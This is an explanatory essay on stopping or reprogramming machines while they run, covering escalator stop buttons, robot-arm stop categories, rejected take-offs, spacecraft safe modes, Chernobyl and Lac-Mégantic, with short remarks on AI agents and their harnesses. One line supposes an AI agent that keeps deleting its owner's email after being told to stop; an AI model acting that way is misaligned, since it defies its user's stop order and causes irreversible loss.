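# Interrupting a sealed-off machine while it is working: reasons to stop or reprogram it, and the risks

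## What a sealed-off machine is, and why people interrupt one

Interrupting a machine means stopping it, or changing its instructions, while it is still working. For household and factory machines, this is usually as simple as using a switch. It is harder when nobody can reach the machine, as with a spacecraft or an implanted pacemaker, or when a sudden halt would spoil the task or make it dangerous.

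The red stop button beside an escalator is about as simple as interruption gets. The legal scholar Oren Perez uses it as the base case in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting dangerous machines. Perez points out that the hazard is in plain view, recognising it takes no expertise, anyone may press the button without asking, and pressing it ordinarily makes riders safer.

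A stop button works only if somebody presses it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The moving steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but none pressed the marked stop button nearby. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

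On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. Elevator World (2026) reported that a fellow rider hit the button this time and that the woman had a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Between the two incidents, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. The escalator and its button were the same both times, but two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference. In June passers-by had stopped another escalator in the area, and City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that rescuers freed the trapped person unhurt.

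An escalator's emergency button stops it at once, and the jolt can injure people who were standing safely on the steps. For ordinary stops, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop", which brought an escalator gently to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The authority once did not publicise its emergency buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

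### Machines that nobody can reach

A sealed-off machine is one that its operators can observe and command only through limited channels while it works. A person at the foot of an escalator can see a trapped rider, press the stop button and watch the steps halt. Each of these acts is harder with a sealed-off machine. Its operators cannot inspect it, so they rely on telemetry, the measurements it sends them, which covers only what the designers fitted a sensor for. To stop the machine they must send a command, which succeeds only if it reaches the machine and enough of the machine is in working order to carry it out. They then need telemetry again to learn the result. If the measurements cease, the machine may have stopped, or it may be running with a broken transmitter.

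A spacecraft is the clearest example, since after launch its operators can reach it only by radio, and on distant missions a signal takes hours to arrive. Radiation keeps everyone away from a reactor core while it runs, so its operators read instruments and move the control rods from another room. A pacemaker lies under the patient's skin, and a clinician adjusts it by radio. Remote staff monitoring a driverless car know only what its sensors send over its mobile connection.

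An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it carry out a task in many steps, such as sorting a mailbox or repairing a program. It is sealed off in a different sense. Anyone may be able to walk up to the computer, but the steps can go by faster than a person can read them, and nobody can read the calculation inside the model the way they would read a dial. The model does not act on the world by itself. Perez notes that when a model is asked to send an email, it outputs a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends the message. That ordinary software is the agent's harness.

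### Reasons to interrupt

People interrupt such machines for six main reasons, and more than one may apply at once.

- The machine is doing harm. The escalator at Davis station was one case; an AI agent that goes on deleting its owner's email after the owner has told it to stop is another.
- A part has failed. When a robot lifts heavy parts, often only a brake inside the motor holds the raised arm at a standstill, and wear or oil can weaken that brake. For arms with people nearby, DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, recommends that on detecting a brake fault the controls move the arm to a safe position at once, if it still can move, and call for a repair.
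- The instructions were wrong, or have changed. A factory may switch to a new model of the part that a robot handles, and the robot's movements may then no longer suit the job.
- An intruder controls it. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, where it could reprogram the controllers that were there to shut the plant down safely.
- A resource is running out. NASA has switched off instruments on the Voyager probes one after another as their power supply weakens.
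- An authority orders it. The US aviation regulator grounded two models of the Boeing 737 in March 2019, and in June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models from all users.

Some of the faults and attacks that give people reason to stop a machine also damage the means of stopping it. The worn brake, for example, must hold the arm up once the motor is off. Triton targeted the plant's own shutdown system, and investigators found the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An operator with good cause to stop a machine may therefore have less reason than usual to expect the stop to work.

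### State and safe state

The same command can be harmless at one moment and dangerous at the next, depending on the machine's state. The state is everything about the machine and its surroundings at a given moment that determines what happens next, including speed, temperature, pressure and the position of a worker who has just stepped under the arm.

Cutting the power to a heavy drum at rest changes nothing. If the drum is spinning fast, an engineer explains in Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, it can keep turning, and remain hazardous, for a long time, because the motor that could have slowed it has no power. An abrupt halt is more dangerous in a chemical plant, which holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. Perez describes how it can set off a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas, which is what the halt was meant to prevent.

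The aim of a stop is therefore to put the machine in a safe state, where it can remain without causing harm. A raised load may hang all night on a sound brake but only for a minute on a worn one. In process plants, the designers define the safe state in advance, and an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to that state when a measurement crosses a set limit. Many of these systems are designed so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state.

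The term "safe state" is mostly undefined for AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state", but Perez objects that the requirement rarely comes with enough detail to determine what counts as one. This matters in practice because tasks an agent has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent can go on having effects after it is switched off.

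### Three ways to stop a robot arm

Machine builders describe how a machine stops in settled terms from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. In July, IEC (2026) was selling the 2016 edition with a 2021 amendment. The standard sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts. A robot arm carrying a heavy part from a conveyor to a bench can illustrate them.

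A category 0 stop is an uncontrolled stop, which cuts the power immediately, whatever the machine is doing. According to the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, so a person standing just outside that path could be in the way. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) explains that machines without strong brakes keep moving until friction stops them, and the parts of the mechanism can fall out of sync with one another.

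A category 1 stop is a controlled stop, in which the machine stays powered while its controls bring it to rest in a set order. The arm slows along its programmed path, and the power goes off once the arm has stopped. This may be quicker than a category 0 stop because the motors can work against the arm's momentum. It also reduces wear on the brakes, so DGUV prefers it for both emergency and ordinary stops wherever the risk assessment allows.

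Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards. The motors hold the arm and the part it is carrying in place, and a safety system checks that the arm does not move. Universal Robots uses all three categories on its arms: 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or has a fault, 1 for the emergency stop, and 2 for protective stops, such as when a person enters the work area.

A robot arm can come to an orderly stop and still drop the part it is holding. Some grippers hold parts by suction. If one draws its electricity through a socket at the robot's wrist, an emergency stop cuts that supply, the suction fails and the part falls. Robotiq, which makes such grippers, warns of this in *Maintaining Grip During Emergency Stop with E‑Pick*, which concerns Universal Robots' arms, whose emergency stop is category 1. Robotiq suggests powering the gripper from the robot's control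 cabinet or adding a backup supply that keeps the suction going for a while. The company also makes a gripper with self-locking fingers, which it says keep hold of a part without any current.

An emergency stop may be only category 0 or category 1. It has to override every other function, and the machine must not start again until somebody resets it by hand. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, and the machine can move again without any further step, so somebody reaching in to free a trapped hand needs more assurance than seeing that the arm has stopped. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, in the US workplace regulator's technical manual, describes an accident that shows the danger. A service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the robot continued on its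 path and struck the worker.

The choice between category 0 and category 1 depends on the machine and the emergency. Category 1 needs working motors and controls while the machine slows down, which is presumably why Universal Robots falls back on category 0 for faults. Control Design gives fire as a case for category 0, and a cold mill, which rolls metal sheet under high tension, as a case for category 1. A sudden loss of power leaves the tension in the sheet, which may then break, while a controlled stop gradually releases the tension before cutting power. Until 2002, NFPA 79, the US standard for industrial machinery, allowed only category 0 for an emergency stop.

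### Stopping, pausing, slowing down and reprogramming

Stopping a machine is often the most drastic of an operator's options. In the strict sense, a stopped machine needs a deliberate act to start again, while a paused one keeps its power and its place in the job. For instance, a stamping press on a controlled stop finishes its cycle and waits. OSHA describes robots that pause in this way when a person comes near and may resume by themselves once the sensors show that everyone has left. Pausing saves time and wear, but a paused machine can move again without anyone's approval.

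A machine running at reduced function keeps working within tighter limits. Some robots slow down as a worker approaches and stop only if the worker comes closer. During programming, when a person may be standing within reach of the robot's arm, its speed is limited to 250 millimetres per second, which is meant to give the person time to step aside. Similarly, after a fault, a spacecraft puts itself into safe mode, a reduced state in which it waits for instructions.

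Reprogramming changes what the machine will do next, with or without stopping it. Engineers have sent new software to the Voyager probes in flight and to pacemakers already inside patients. Reprogramming is the only one of the four that can remove a fault in the instructions, but it can also introduce a new one. The time around a change can also be dangerous. Swedish and Japanese studies that OSHA cites found that many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, rather than during normal operation.

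### When standing still is not safe

All of this assumes that a machine is safe, or can be made safe, once it stops, which isn't true of an aircraft in flight. Its wings hold it up only while it moves through the air, so it must descend if the engines are cut. It can stop safely only on the ground, after a landing that needs working controls and a runway. If the landing goes badly, the pilot interrupts it by adding power and climbing away, because it is safer to keep flying for the next few minutes.

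Other sealed-off machines share the difficulty to different degrees. A spacecraft cannot halt in its orbit, so it keeps moving in its safe state, typically with its solar panels towards the Sun and its radio able to receive. A pacemaker cannot safely be turned off if the patient depends on it for every beat. A driverless car can usually stop where it is, but on a railway crossing it is in more danger at rest than moving. The standard for emergency stops allows for such cases by exempting machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk (ISO, 2015). Operators of these machines still need a way to intervene, and it has to bring the machine to a condition it can maintain while running.

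## Deciding whether to interrupt, and by when

When a running machine seems to be going wrong, its operator can stop it at once, let it finish, or investigate before choosing. The operator can compare these options by their expected losses. An option's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. This is the average loss the option would lead to if the same situation came up many times.

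Suppose an operator cannot tell whether a machine is in a harmless state, which has a probability of 0.9, or a dangerous one, which has a probability of 0.1. Stopping the machine causes a loss of 1 in the harmless state, perhaps from a spoiled batch, and a loss of 1,000 in the dangerous state, because the halt itself causes an accident. Letting the machine finish causes a loss of 50 in either state.

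Stopping a machine sometimes does harm. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button seconds before the reactor exploded. At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, firefighters shut down a locomotive whose engine was keeping a parked oil train's air brakes charged.

| Choice | Loss in the harmless state (0.9) | Loss in the dangerous state (0.1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
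| Stop at once | 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 |
| Let it finish | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Diagnose for ten minutes, then choose | 1 + 10*h* | 50 + 10*h* | 5.9 + 10*h* |

Stopping at once causes a smaller loss than letting the machine finish in nine cases out of ten, but its average loss is twice as large because the loss in the tenth case is so great. If ten minutes of diagnosis reveals the machine's true state, the operator can stop a machine that is safe to stop, for a loss of 1, and let one that is dangerous to stop finish, for a loss of 50. The average loss is then 5.9, plus the harm the machine does during the diagnosis, shown in the table as *h* per minute. Ten minutes of diagnosis is therefore better than letting the machine finish as long as *h* is below about 4.4. If *h* is 2, diagnosis is better only if it takes less than about 22 minutes.

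### Where the numbers fail

The result depends heavily on the probability of 0.1, and operators rarely know such a figure. If the probability of the dangerous state were below about 0.05, stopping the machine without a diagnosis would be better than letting it finish. So when there is no time for diagnosis, an operator who estimates the probability at 0.1 should let the machine run, but one who estimates it at 0.04 should stop it. If the fault is rare, there may have been too few cases to tell which estimate is right.

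Diagnosis can also be wrong. If it mistakes one in five dangerous states for harmless ones, the expected loss rises from 5.9 to 24.9, and the most harm per minute at which diagnosis is still worthwhile falls to about 2.5. If the accident also causes a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the expected loss rises to 204.9, and letting the machine finish is better even if diagnosis takes no time.

Average losses are a less useful guide when the harm may be irreversible. A company that runs thousands of identical pumps will see something close to the average loss, but a space agency with one probe will see a single outcome, and no number of stops with small losses makes up for a death. One response is to rule out any choice that carries more than a tiny chance of irreparable loss, then compare average losses among the rest. This rule can favour either waiting or stopping. If stopping might wreck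 the machine, the operator should look first, but if an AI agent is deleting files that have no backup, the irreversible harm comes from letting it run.

Engineers often make the comparison without numbers. In February 2026 the power on NASA's Voyager 1 probe dropped unexpectedly during a planned manoeuvre. A further dip could have triggered an automatic routine that switches off parts of the spacecraft. Hindustan Times' *A light-day from home, Voyager 1 still runs on fading plutonium* reports that recovery would then have been long and risky. In April the engineers shut down a working science instrument, accepting a certain but modest loss to reduce the risk of a much larger one.

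### A deadline set before the run begins

In the worked example, the loss from waiting rises steadily. In practice it may jump, so that stopping does little harm before a certain moment and is disastrous after it, as with an airliner accelerating down a runway. The crew has no time to weigh expected losses during the run, so a single speed, known as V1, is calculated before it begins.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* gives V1 two meanings when an aircraft is as heavy as the runway allows. It is the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still halt on the runway, and the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue the takeoff, and be 35 feet (about 11 metres) above the ground at the runway's end.

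Two distances determine V1. The calculation of the stopping distance assumes that the aircraft accelerates with all engines until one fails, at least a second before V1. At V1 the pilot begins to brake, cuts the thrust and raises the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help the wheels to grip. On a dry runway the calculation leaves out reverse thrust, so using it gives a small reserve. Test pilots, who know that the failure is coming, typically complete these actions within a second. Airline pilots do not know, so the rules add an allowance, which in one version is the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds without braking. The published stopping distance is typically 400 to 600 feet (120 to 180 metres) longer than the distance measured in tests.

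For the other distance, the same engine fails at the same point, but the pilot continues on the remaining power until the aircraft is 35 feet up. Raising V1 lengthens the stop because the aircraft is going faster when braking starts, while lowering it lengthens the continued take-off because the aircraft must gain more of its speed with an engine out. The V1 that makes the two distances equal allows the heaviest take-off from a given runway, and is usually the one the crew receives.

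V1 is often called the "decision speed", which the FAA considers misleading because the pilot must take the first action to stop by V1 and so must decide earlier. The two-second allowance covers only the time needed to work the controls. In its training slides, ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, tells the pilot who calls out V1 to finish the call just as the aircraft reaches that speed, so that nobody decides to stop afterwards.

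A small delay matters because a heavy jet near V1 covers 200 to 300 feet (60 to 90 metres) every second and is still gaining speed. Starting the stop a second or two late can use several hundred more feet of runway, and an aircraft at the weight limit has none to spare. A lighter aircraft has some margin, but few airlines tell their crews how much. The FAA therefore advises crews not to begin a stop above V1, however much runway seems to be left, unless they have reason to think the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly.

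Stopping becomes riskier long before V1, and crews are taught to need a stronger reason to stop as they speed up. The ICAO slides list eight grounds for rejecting a take-off at low speed, including a burst tyre, an odd vibration and any system failure. At high speed, only two remain: an engine failure or fire, and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly.

### What rejected take-offs show

By the end of 2003, Western-built jets had made about 430 million take-offs. The FAA estimates that crews rejected about one in 3,000. Over three-quarters of these stops began at 80 knots (about 150 km/h) or less, and those slower stops almost never led to an accident. But 97 aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Of these overruns, 57 were accidents, which killed more than 400 people in all, and 40 were serious incidents.

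In 55% of the overruns, the crew began to stop above V1. In its review, the FAA also judged that the aircraft could have continued the take-off and landed safely in about 52% of the overruns. Engine failures or engine warnings prompted only about a fifth of the stops. In one case, a cockpit side window came open four knots above V1. The crew rejected the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the runway, hit a blast fence and caught fire.

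Another crew noticed a vibration at 120 knots. It grew worse, and four to eight seconds passed before the captain began to stop, just after V1. The aircraft left the runway at 35 knots and came to rest with its nose in a swamp. Investigators found that two tyres had failed. Taking a few seconds to diagnose the problem would have done little harm in a machine with no deadline, but here it left the aircraft too little runway to stop.

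These figures come from failures, so they cannot be used to compare the risks of stopping and continuing. When an aircraft continues with a burst tyre and lands normally, the event is seldom recorded outside its own airline. The FAA also acknowledges that nobody can be sure how each flight would have ended had the crew continued, or what the crew could see at the time. Still, its review found virtually no airline flight in which the crew chose to continue and the aircraft was then unable to. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR (2010) also describes stops from above V1 as rare but liable to end in serious accidents.

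Pilots have needed the exception for an aircraft that cannot fly. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new* cites the 2017 accident of an MD-83 airliner as a case where rejecting the take-off above V1 was right. A fixed deadline replaces the pilot's judgement for the great majority of faults, but it works badly for the few its designers did not anticipate.

### The stop that crews rarely make

Perez distinguishes two ways a stop can fail: nobody uses it when they should, or somebody uses it without cause. Many of the take-off overruns were of the second kind, but the first is more of a problem in landings.

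Airlines set criteria for a stable approach, such as the right speed and rate of descent by a certain height. If an approach does not meet them, the crew must normally climb away, a maneuver called a go-around. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3% of those and land in the rest.

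The foundation commissioned *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), a study chaired by Blajev and Curtis, to find out why compliance is so poor. Part of the reason may be that a go-around always uses fuel, causes delay and adds work, while most unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing. Each such landing gives the crew a little more reason to think the rule is stricter than it needs to be.

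They may be partly right, as we cannot tell from the 3% figure alone whether crews take too many risks or the criteria catch too many harmless approaches. The accident record suggests that going around more often would help. Aviation Week's *Checklist* describes a foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft ran off the side or end of a runway. The study found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. But in just over half of the landing excursions, the approach was stable and only the landing became unstable, so crews who followed the approach criteria perfectly would still have needed to be ready to break off during the landing.

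### When safe mode is the greater danger

A spacecraft far from Earth has to make some of these decisions by itself, because help from Earth would arrive too late. It usually responds to a serious fault by entering safe mode. During a long cruise this does little harm, since the spacecraft can drift for days while engineers work out what went wrong.

To enter orbit around a planet, a spacecraft must fire its engines at a particular point to lose enough speed for the planet's gravity to hold it. If the engines stop too soon, it can fly past and continue around the Sun, and it cannot try again an hour later. Designers therefore suppress or restrict safe mode during such manoeuvres. They may set the computer to ignore lesser faults, or to restart and return to its task without waiting for instructions. The drawback is that the spacecraft carries on with a fault that nobody on Earth has examined.

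The European-Japanese probe BepiColombo came close to suffering the consequences of an early stop when it arrived at Mercury. On 21 November 2026 it began a burn to settle into orbit. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* reports that when the signal returned after a scheduled break in contact, controllers found the probe in safe mode and the burn cut short. The agency traced the problem to a software glitch. The burn should have lasted 37 minutes, and LBC's *Eight-year mission to Mercury 'on track' despite spacecraft software glitch* puts the change in speed at about 77% of the planned amount.

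BepiColombo's shortened braking burn was still enough to put it into orbit around Mercury. Clubic's *BepiColombo a écourté son freinage mais orbite autour de Mercure* explains that the probe had spent eight years slowing down, so it arrived slowly enough for Mercury's gravity to hold it for several orbits even before the burn made the capture stable. It now circles the planet every 75 hours instead of the planned 58, and engineers have recalculated the remaining burns. A faster arrival would have left much less margin for an interrupted burn.

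The controllers needed about four hours of analysis to learn whether the probe was in orbit, according to Head Topics' *BepiColombo reaches Mercury orbit after thruster burn cut short by software glitch*. The glitch was a timing mismatch between the guidance software and the thruster controls. The team could simulate it but had not used it in training for the arrival. ESA later calculated that it had a one in six chance of occurring. If the team had known that beforehand, they would have had a strong reason to change the software or the conditions for ending the burn.

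### New Horizons, ten days from Pluto

On 4 July 2015, NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode ten days before it was due to pass Pluto. It could not stop at the planet or come back for a second pass. Lakdawalla reported in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (2015) that the main computer became overloaded while compressing stored data and writing the flyby commands into its permanent memory at the same time. The probe switched to its backup computer and stopped its observations.

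Controllers lost the signal because the main computer's side of the spacecraft had stopped transmitting. They knew that the backup would take about an hour to start, looked for its signal then, and regained contact within 90 minutes. Nothing they could have sent would have restored contact that quickly, since a signal took about four and a half hours to travel each way. NASA concluded that the cause was a timing flaw in the command sequence and that the spacecraft had no hardware or software fault.

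The probe left safe mode on 5 July, but SpaceNews reports that the team put off further observations until 7 July, when the flyby sequence would start. Alan Stern, who led the mission's science, chose to spend all the time on recovery and on checking that sequence. Because of the interruption, the team lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, none of them necessary for the mission's main goals. The decision was unusually clear because the team knew what it would lose by waiting, when the wait had to end and how much more the flyby mattered.

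The same fault would have had a different effect during the flyby. For those days the designers had provided an "encounter mode", in which the computer restarts after a fault and rejoins its timetable without going into safe mode. Recovery takes about seven minutes, so the planners scheduled each of the most important observations twice, far enough apart that a single restart could not spoil both.

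### Voyager 1's 48 hours of silence

On 18 October 2026, NASA's antennas could not detect Voyager 1 during a scheduled session, nor could they a day later. The signal came back on 20 October, before engineers had sent any commands to deal with the problem. NASA JPL, which runs the mission, has found that one group of thrusters went offline and their backups turned on. The spacecraft makes this switch automatically when its computers detect a fault. Engineers do not yet know what caused the loss of contact.

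The timing makes it hard to tell whether the team was right to wait. A signal took almost 24 hours to reach the spacecraft, so a command sent when the first session failed would have arrived on 19 October, at about the time the spacecraft sent the signal that reached Earth on the 20th. If the engineers had sent a command then, they would have seen contact return just when they expected a reply, and they might well have credited the command.

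In this episode the spacecraft restored contact without help, but that doesn't show that waiting was better than acting, since nobody knows what a command would have done. Waiting was also risky. The thrusters keep the antenna pointed at Earth, and if the backups had failed too, the spacecraft might have drifted until no command could reach it. The engineers would have had no way to calculate how long they had to act before that happened.

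Earlier commands to Voyager 1 have both fixed problems and caused them. Not long after Voyager 2 passed Neptune in 1989, Voyager 1 began sending a radio signal with no data in it. NASA JPL reported at the time that a reset command corrected the fault. In October 2024, the team told the spacecraft to turn on a heater. NASA reported that this command triggered the spacecraft's fault protection, after which antennas on Earth could not find its signal.

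After the 2024 fault, engineers found a faint signal from a backup transmitter that the spacecraft had not used since 1981. They did not switch the main transmitter back on, because they did not yet know what had shut it down. According to ZME Science's *Voyager 1 forced to turn to vintage transmitter to call home*, they first sent a command to confirm that the backup was working. A small step like this lets engineers learn more while keeping riskier options open, which is very useful when each exchange takes two days.

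Voyager 1 recovered in October 2026, but on 14 November the team learned that it had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). Its radio signal still arrives, and *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) quotes the project manager as confident that the data will return. NASA was still diagnosing the fault on 27 November (Tangermann, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that the agency is investigating a possible connection with the October silence. If the two share a cause, the fault had only eased temporarily when the signal returned in October.

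## Finding out what state the machine is in

Voyager 1's engineers at least know that something is wrong. Operators are in a harder position when their instruments look normal but don't measure the source of the danger. They may then take a step that has been safe many times before, without knowing that it is now dangerous.

### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, the crew of the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was testing whether a turbine could still power some of the pumps as it spun to a halt. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the button that drives the control rods into the core, and six or seven seconds later the reactor exploded. Crews used this button for routine shutdowns as well as emergencies.

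A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so lowering them normally slows the reaction. In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, water carried the heat away and absorbed some neutrons, so losing water from the core sped up the reaction.

Most of the rods entered from above, and below the absorbing part of nearly every one hung a graphite section 4.5 metres long. When an operator raised a rod, the graphite filled the space that the absorber had left and kept water out of it, which gave each rod a larger effect. But the core was 7 metres high, so the graphite under a fully raised rod did not reach the bottom. Lowering the rod from there had two opposite effects:

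1. The absorber entered the top of the core and slowed the reaction there.
2. The graphite moved down and pushed out the 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom sped up.

The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push the water out. The absorber would have taken 18 seconds to travel all the way down, but the reactor exploded before it was halfway down.

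Which effect was larger depended on where in the core the reaction was strongest, which depended on xenon-135, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the reaction. At steady power, the reaction destroys xenon about as fast as it forms. When the power drops, xenon keeps forming from material already in the fuel, but there are fewer neutrons to destroy it. The crew had held the reactor at half power for much of the previous day because the grid needed the electricity, and during the night the power fell almost to nothing. To raise the power again despite the xenon, they raised most of the rods. If the xenon had already weakened the reaction in the upper half, the absorbers arriving there had little effect, while the graphite was speeding up the reaction in the lower half.

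Mercier and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation with a program that follows simulated neutrons through a model of the core. They compared the reactivity when the rods were fully raised and when they were just starting down. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. If each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the last, the reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is zero for a steady reaction and positive for a growing one. Engineers often count it in pcm, or hundred-thousandths.

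Inserting the rods lowered the reactivity by 344 pcm without xenon, as a shutdown should, but raised it by 396 pcm with xenon in the upper half. Starting from a steady reaction, that increase would make each generation of neutrons about 0.4% larger than the last, and the generations follow one another so quickly that the growth soon adds up.

The model is much simpler than the reactor. It has nine channels in a square, seven with fuel and two with rods, and assumes this pattern repeats sideways forever. The real core had 211 rods among some 1,660 fuel channels, so rods took up about one channel in nine, compared with two in nine in the model. The xenon may also have been distributed differently than in the model. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the United Nations' nuclear agency, puts the heaviest xenon in the middle of the core, which left the top and bottom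 running almost as two separate reactors. Power at the bottom could then surge whatever the absorbers did at the top. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the rods could have had the wrong effect than of how large that effect was.

The crew had no instrument that showed any of this. At such low power they relied mainly on detectors outside the core, which all sat at mid-height and so could not show whether the reaction was concentrated at the top or the bottom. A better clue was the rod margin, which is the absorbing capacity still in the core, expressed as a number of rods. The rules set a minimum of 15. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* gives the margin just before the test as eight, but that figure comes from calculations made after the accident. On the night, a computer 50 metres from the control desk calculated the margin, but it took 10 to 15 minutes and had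 become unreliable.

The crew might have continued even if they had known the right figure. They understood the limit as a way to keep the power even across the core, and did not know that with too few rods inserted, the shutdown system could speed up the reaction. Engineers had discovered this effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but nobody made them before the accident.

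Engineers disagree about what began the surge. When the test started, four of the eight pumps feeding water to the core began to slow down. A weaker flow lets more water turn to steam, which speeds up the reaction. The IAEA review concludes that the weaker flow probably added to the surge and that the rods were probably decisive, but that nobody knows for certain what started it. Mercier and colleagues name the pumps as a possible trigger and write that the operators pressed the button because they saw the power rising.

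Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who drew up the test and was in the control room, rejected this account. In a reply in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov wrote that the flow fell by only 10% in 36 seconds, that the automatic controls handled the change, and that the operator calmly pressed the button to shut the reactor down when the work was done. Dyatlov had gone to prison over the accident and had a strong motive to blame the design, but a chronology in the same magazine fits his claim. It puts the first alarms for rising power three seconds after the operator pressed the button. By then the power had passed 530 megawatts, up from 200, so a smaller rise could have happened before the button was pressed.

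If Dyatlov is right, shutting down the reactor caused the accident, and if he is wrong, it probably made an existing surge much worse. He also argued that cancelling the test would have changed nothing, because the crew would have shut the reactor down with the same button.

### The brake test at Lac-Mégantic

At Chernobyl, the stop directly caused the damage within seconds. The stop at Lac-Mégantic was reasonable and worked as intended, but it also removed a safeguard against a different hazard, and the effect took an hour to appear.

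Late on 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train for the night on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about 11.6 kilometres (7.2 miles) uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's investigation report, *Runaway and main-track derailment*, describes three sets of brakes. The automatic brakes act on every car and the independent brakes only on the locomotives. Both use compressed air, which a running locomotive supplies. The hand brakes are mechanical, and someone has to tighten each one by hand.

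All air brakes leak, so the railway's rules forbade relying on them to hold a parked train. The engineer was supposed to set enough hand brakes, release all the air brakes and check that the train did not move. He set seven hand brakes and released the automatic brakes, but left the independent brakes on. The train did not move, so he concluded that the hand brakes were enough.

The investigators later estimated the braking force at each stage. Holding the train on that slope took about 146,700 pounds (67 tonnes).

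| Situation | Independent brakes (pounds) | Hand brakes (pounds) | Total (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test as the engineer did it | 215,500 | 48,600 | 264,100 |
| The test with all air brakes released | 0 | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| An hour after the last engine stopped | 97,400 | 48,600 | 146,000 |

The independent brakes could hold the train by themselves, so the test would have given the same result with no hand brakes set. The test had seemed reliable on earlier nights. Other engineers at the railway also left the independent brakes on, and no train had run away from Nantes, because crews always left one locomotive running to keep up the air pressure.

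One of the seven hand brakes was not working. Winding on that locomotive's brake should have tripped a valve that let air out of a cylinder so that the brake could grip. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Laboratory Report LP185/2013* describes wear that stopped the valve from tripping even with the brake chain wound to its limit. The chain tightened as usual, so the brake appeared to be on. A working valve would have added only 4,830 pounds of force, far too little to hold the train. The investigators estimated that the engineer needed 15 to 20 hand brakes, so even the nine in the railway's table of minimums would not have been enough.

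The lead locomotive, the only one still running, had been smoking when the engineer left. At 11:40 pm somebody reported that it was on fire. Firefighters put the fire out by cutting off the fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, both in keeping with the railway's instructions. The engine stopped just before midnight, which also stopped the compressor that supplied air to the brakes.

The train stood still for another hour while the pressure leaked away. At 12:58 am the independent brakes and hand brakes together no longer had quite enough force to hold the train, and it began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour (105 km/h) and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15 am. About 6 million litres of oil spilled and caught fire, and 47 people died.

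Other safeguards might have held the train, but none of them acted:

- A fall in air pressure can make the automatic brakes apply themselves, but only if it is faster than about 3 pounds per square inch a minute. The pressure fell at about 1.
- On most locomotives, switching off the breakers applies the brakes throughout the train. A previous owner had wired this one's safety device straight to the battery, so it stayed on.
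- Two of the other locomotives could restart themselves when brake pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down by hand, which disabled the feature.

The firefighters were right to stop a burning engine. Someone also needed to start another locomotive or apply more hand brakes, but no one at the scene knew that. The railway had sent a track foreman who had no experience of operating locomotives. The traffic controller on the phone knew that every engine was off and had parked trains at Nantes himself, but he assumed that the engineer had set enough hand brakes. Perez argues that rules on stopping need to settle whose knowledge counts, as well as who may order a stop. A rule requiring the opinion of someone who understood the brakes before everybody left would have helped in this case.

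After the derailment, the locomotives ran through the town and stopped in two groups on an upward slope. About 90 minutes later, during the evacuation, the front group rolled back towards the town and hit the other group at 8 miles per hour (13 km/h). The air brakes had no pressure left, and the hand brakes lost some of their grip as the wheels and brake shoes cooled.

### Familiar alarms at La Porte

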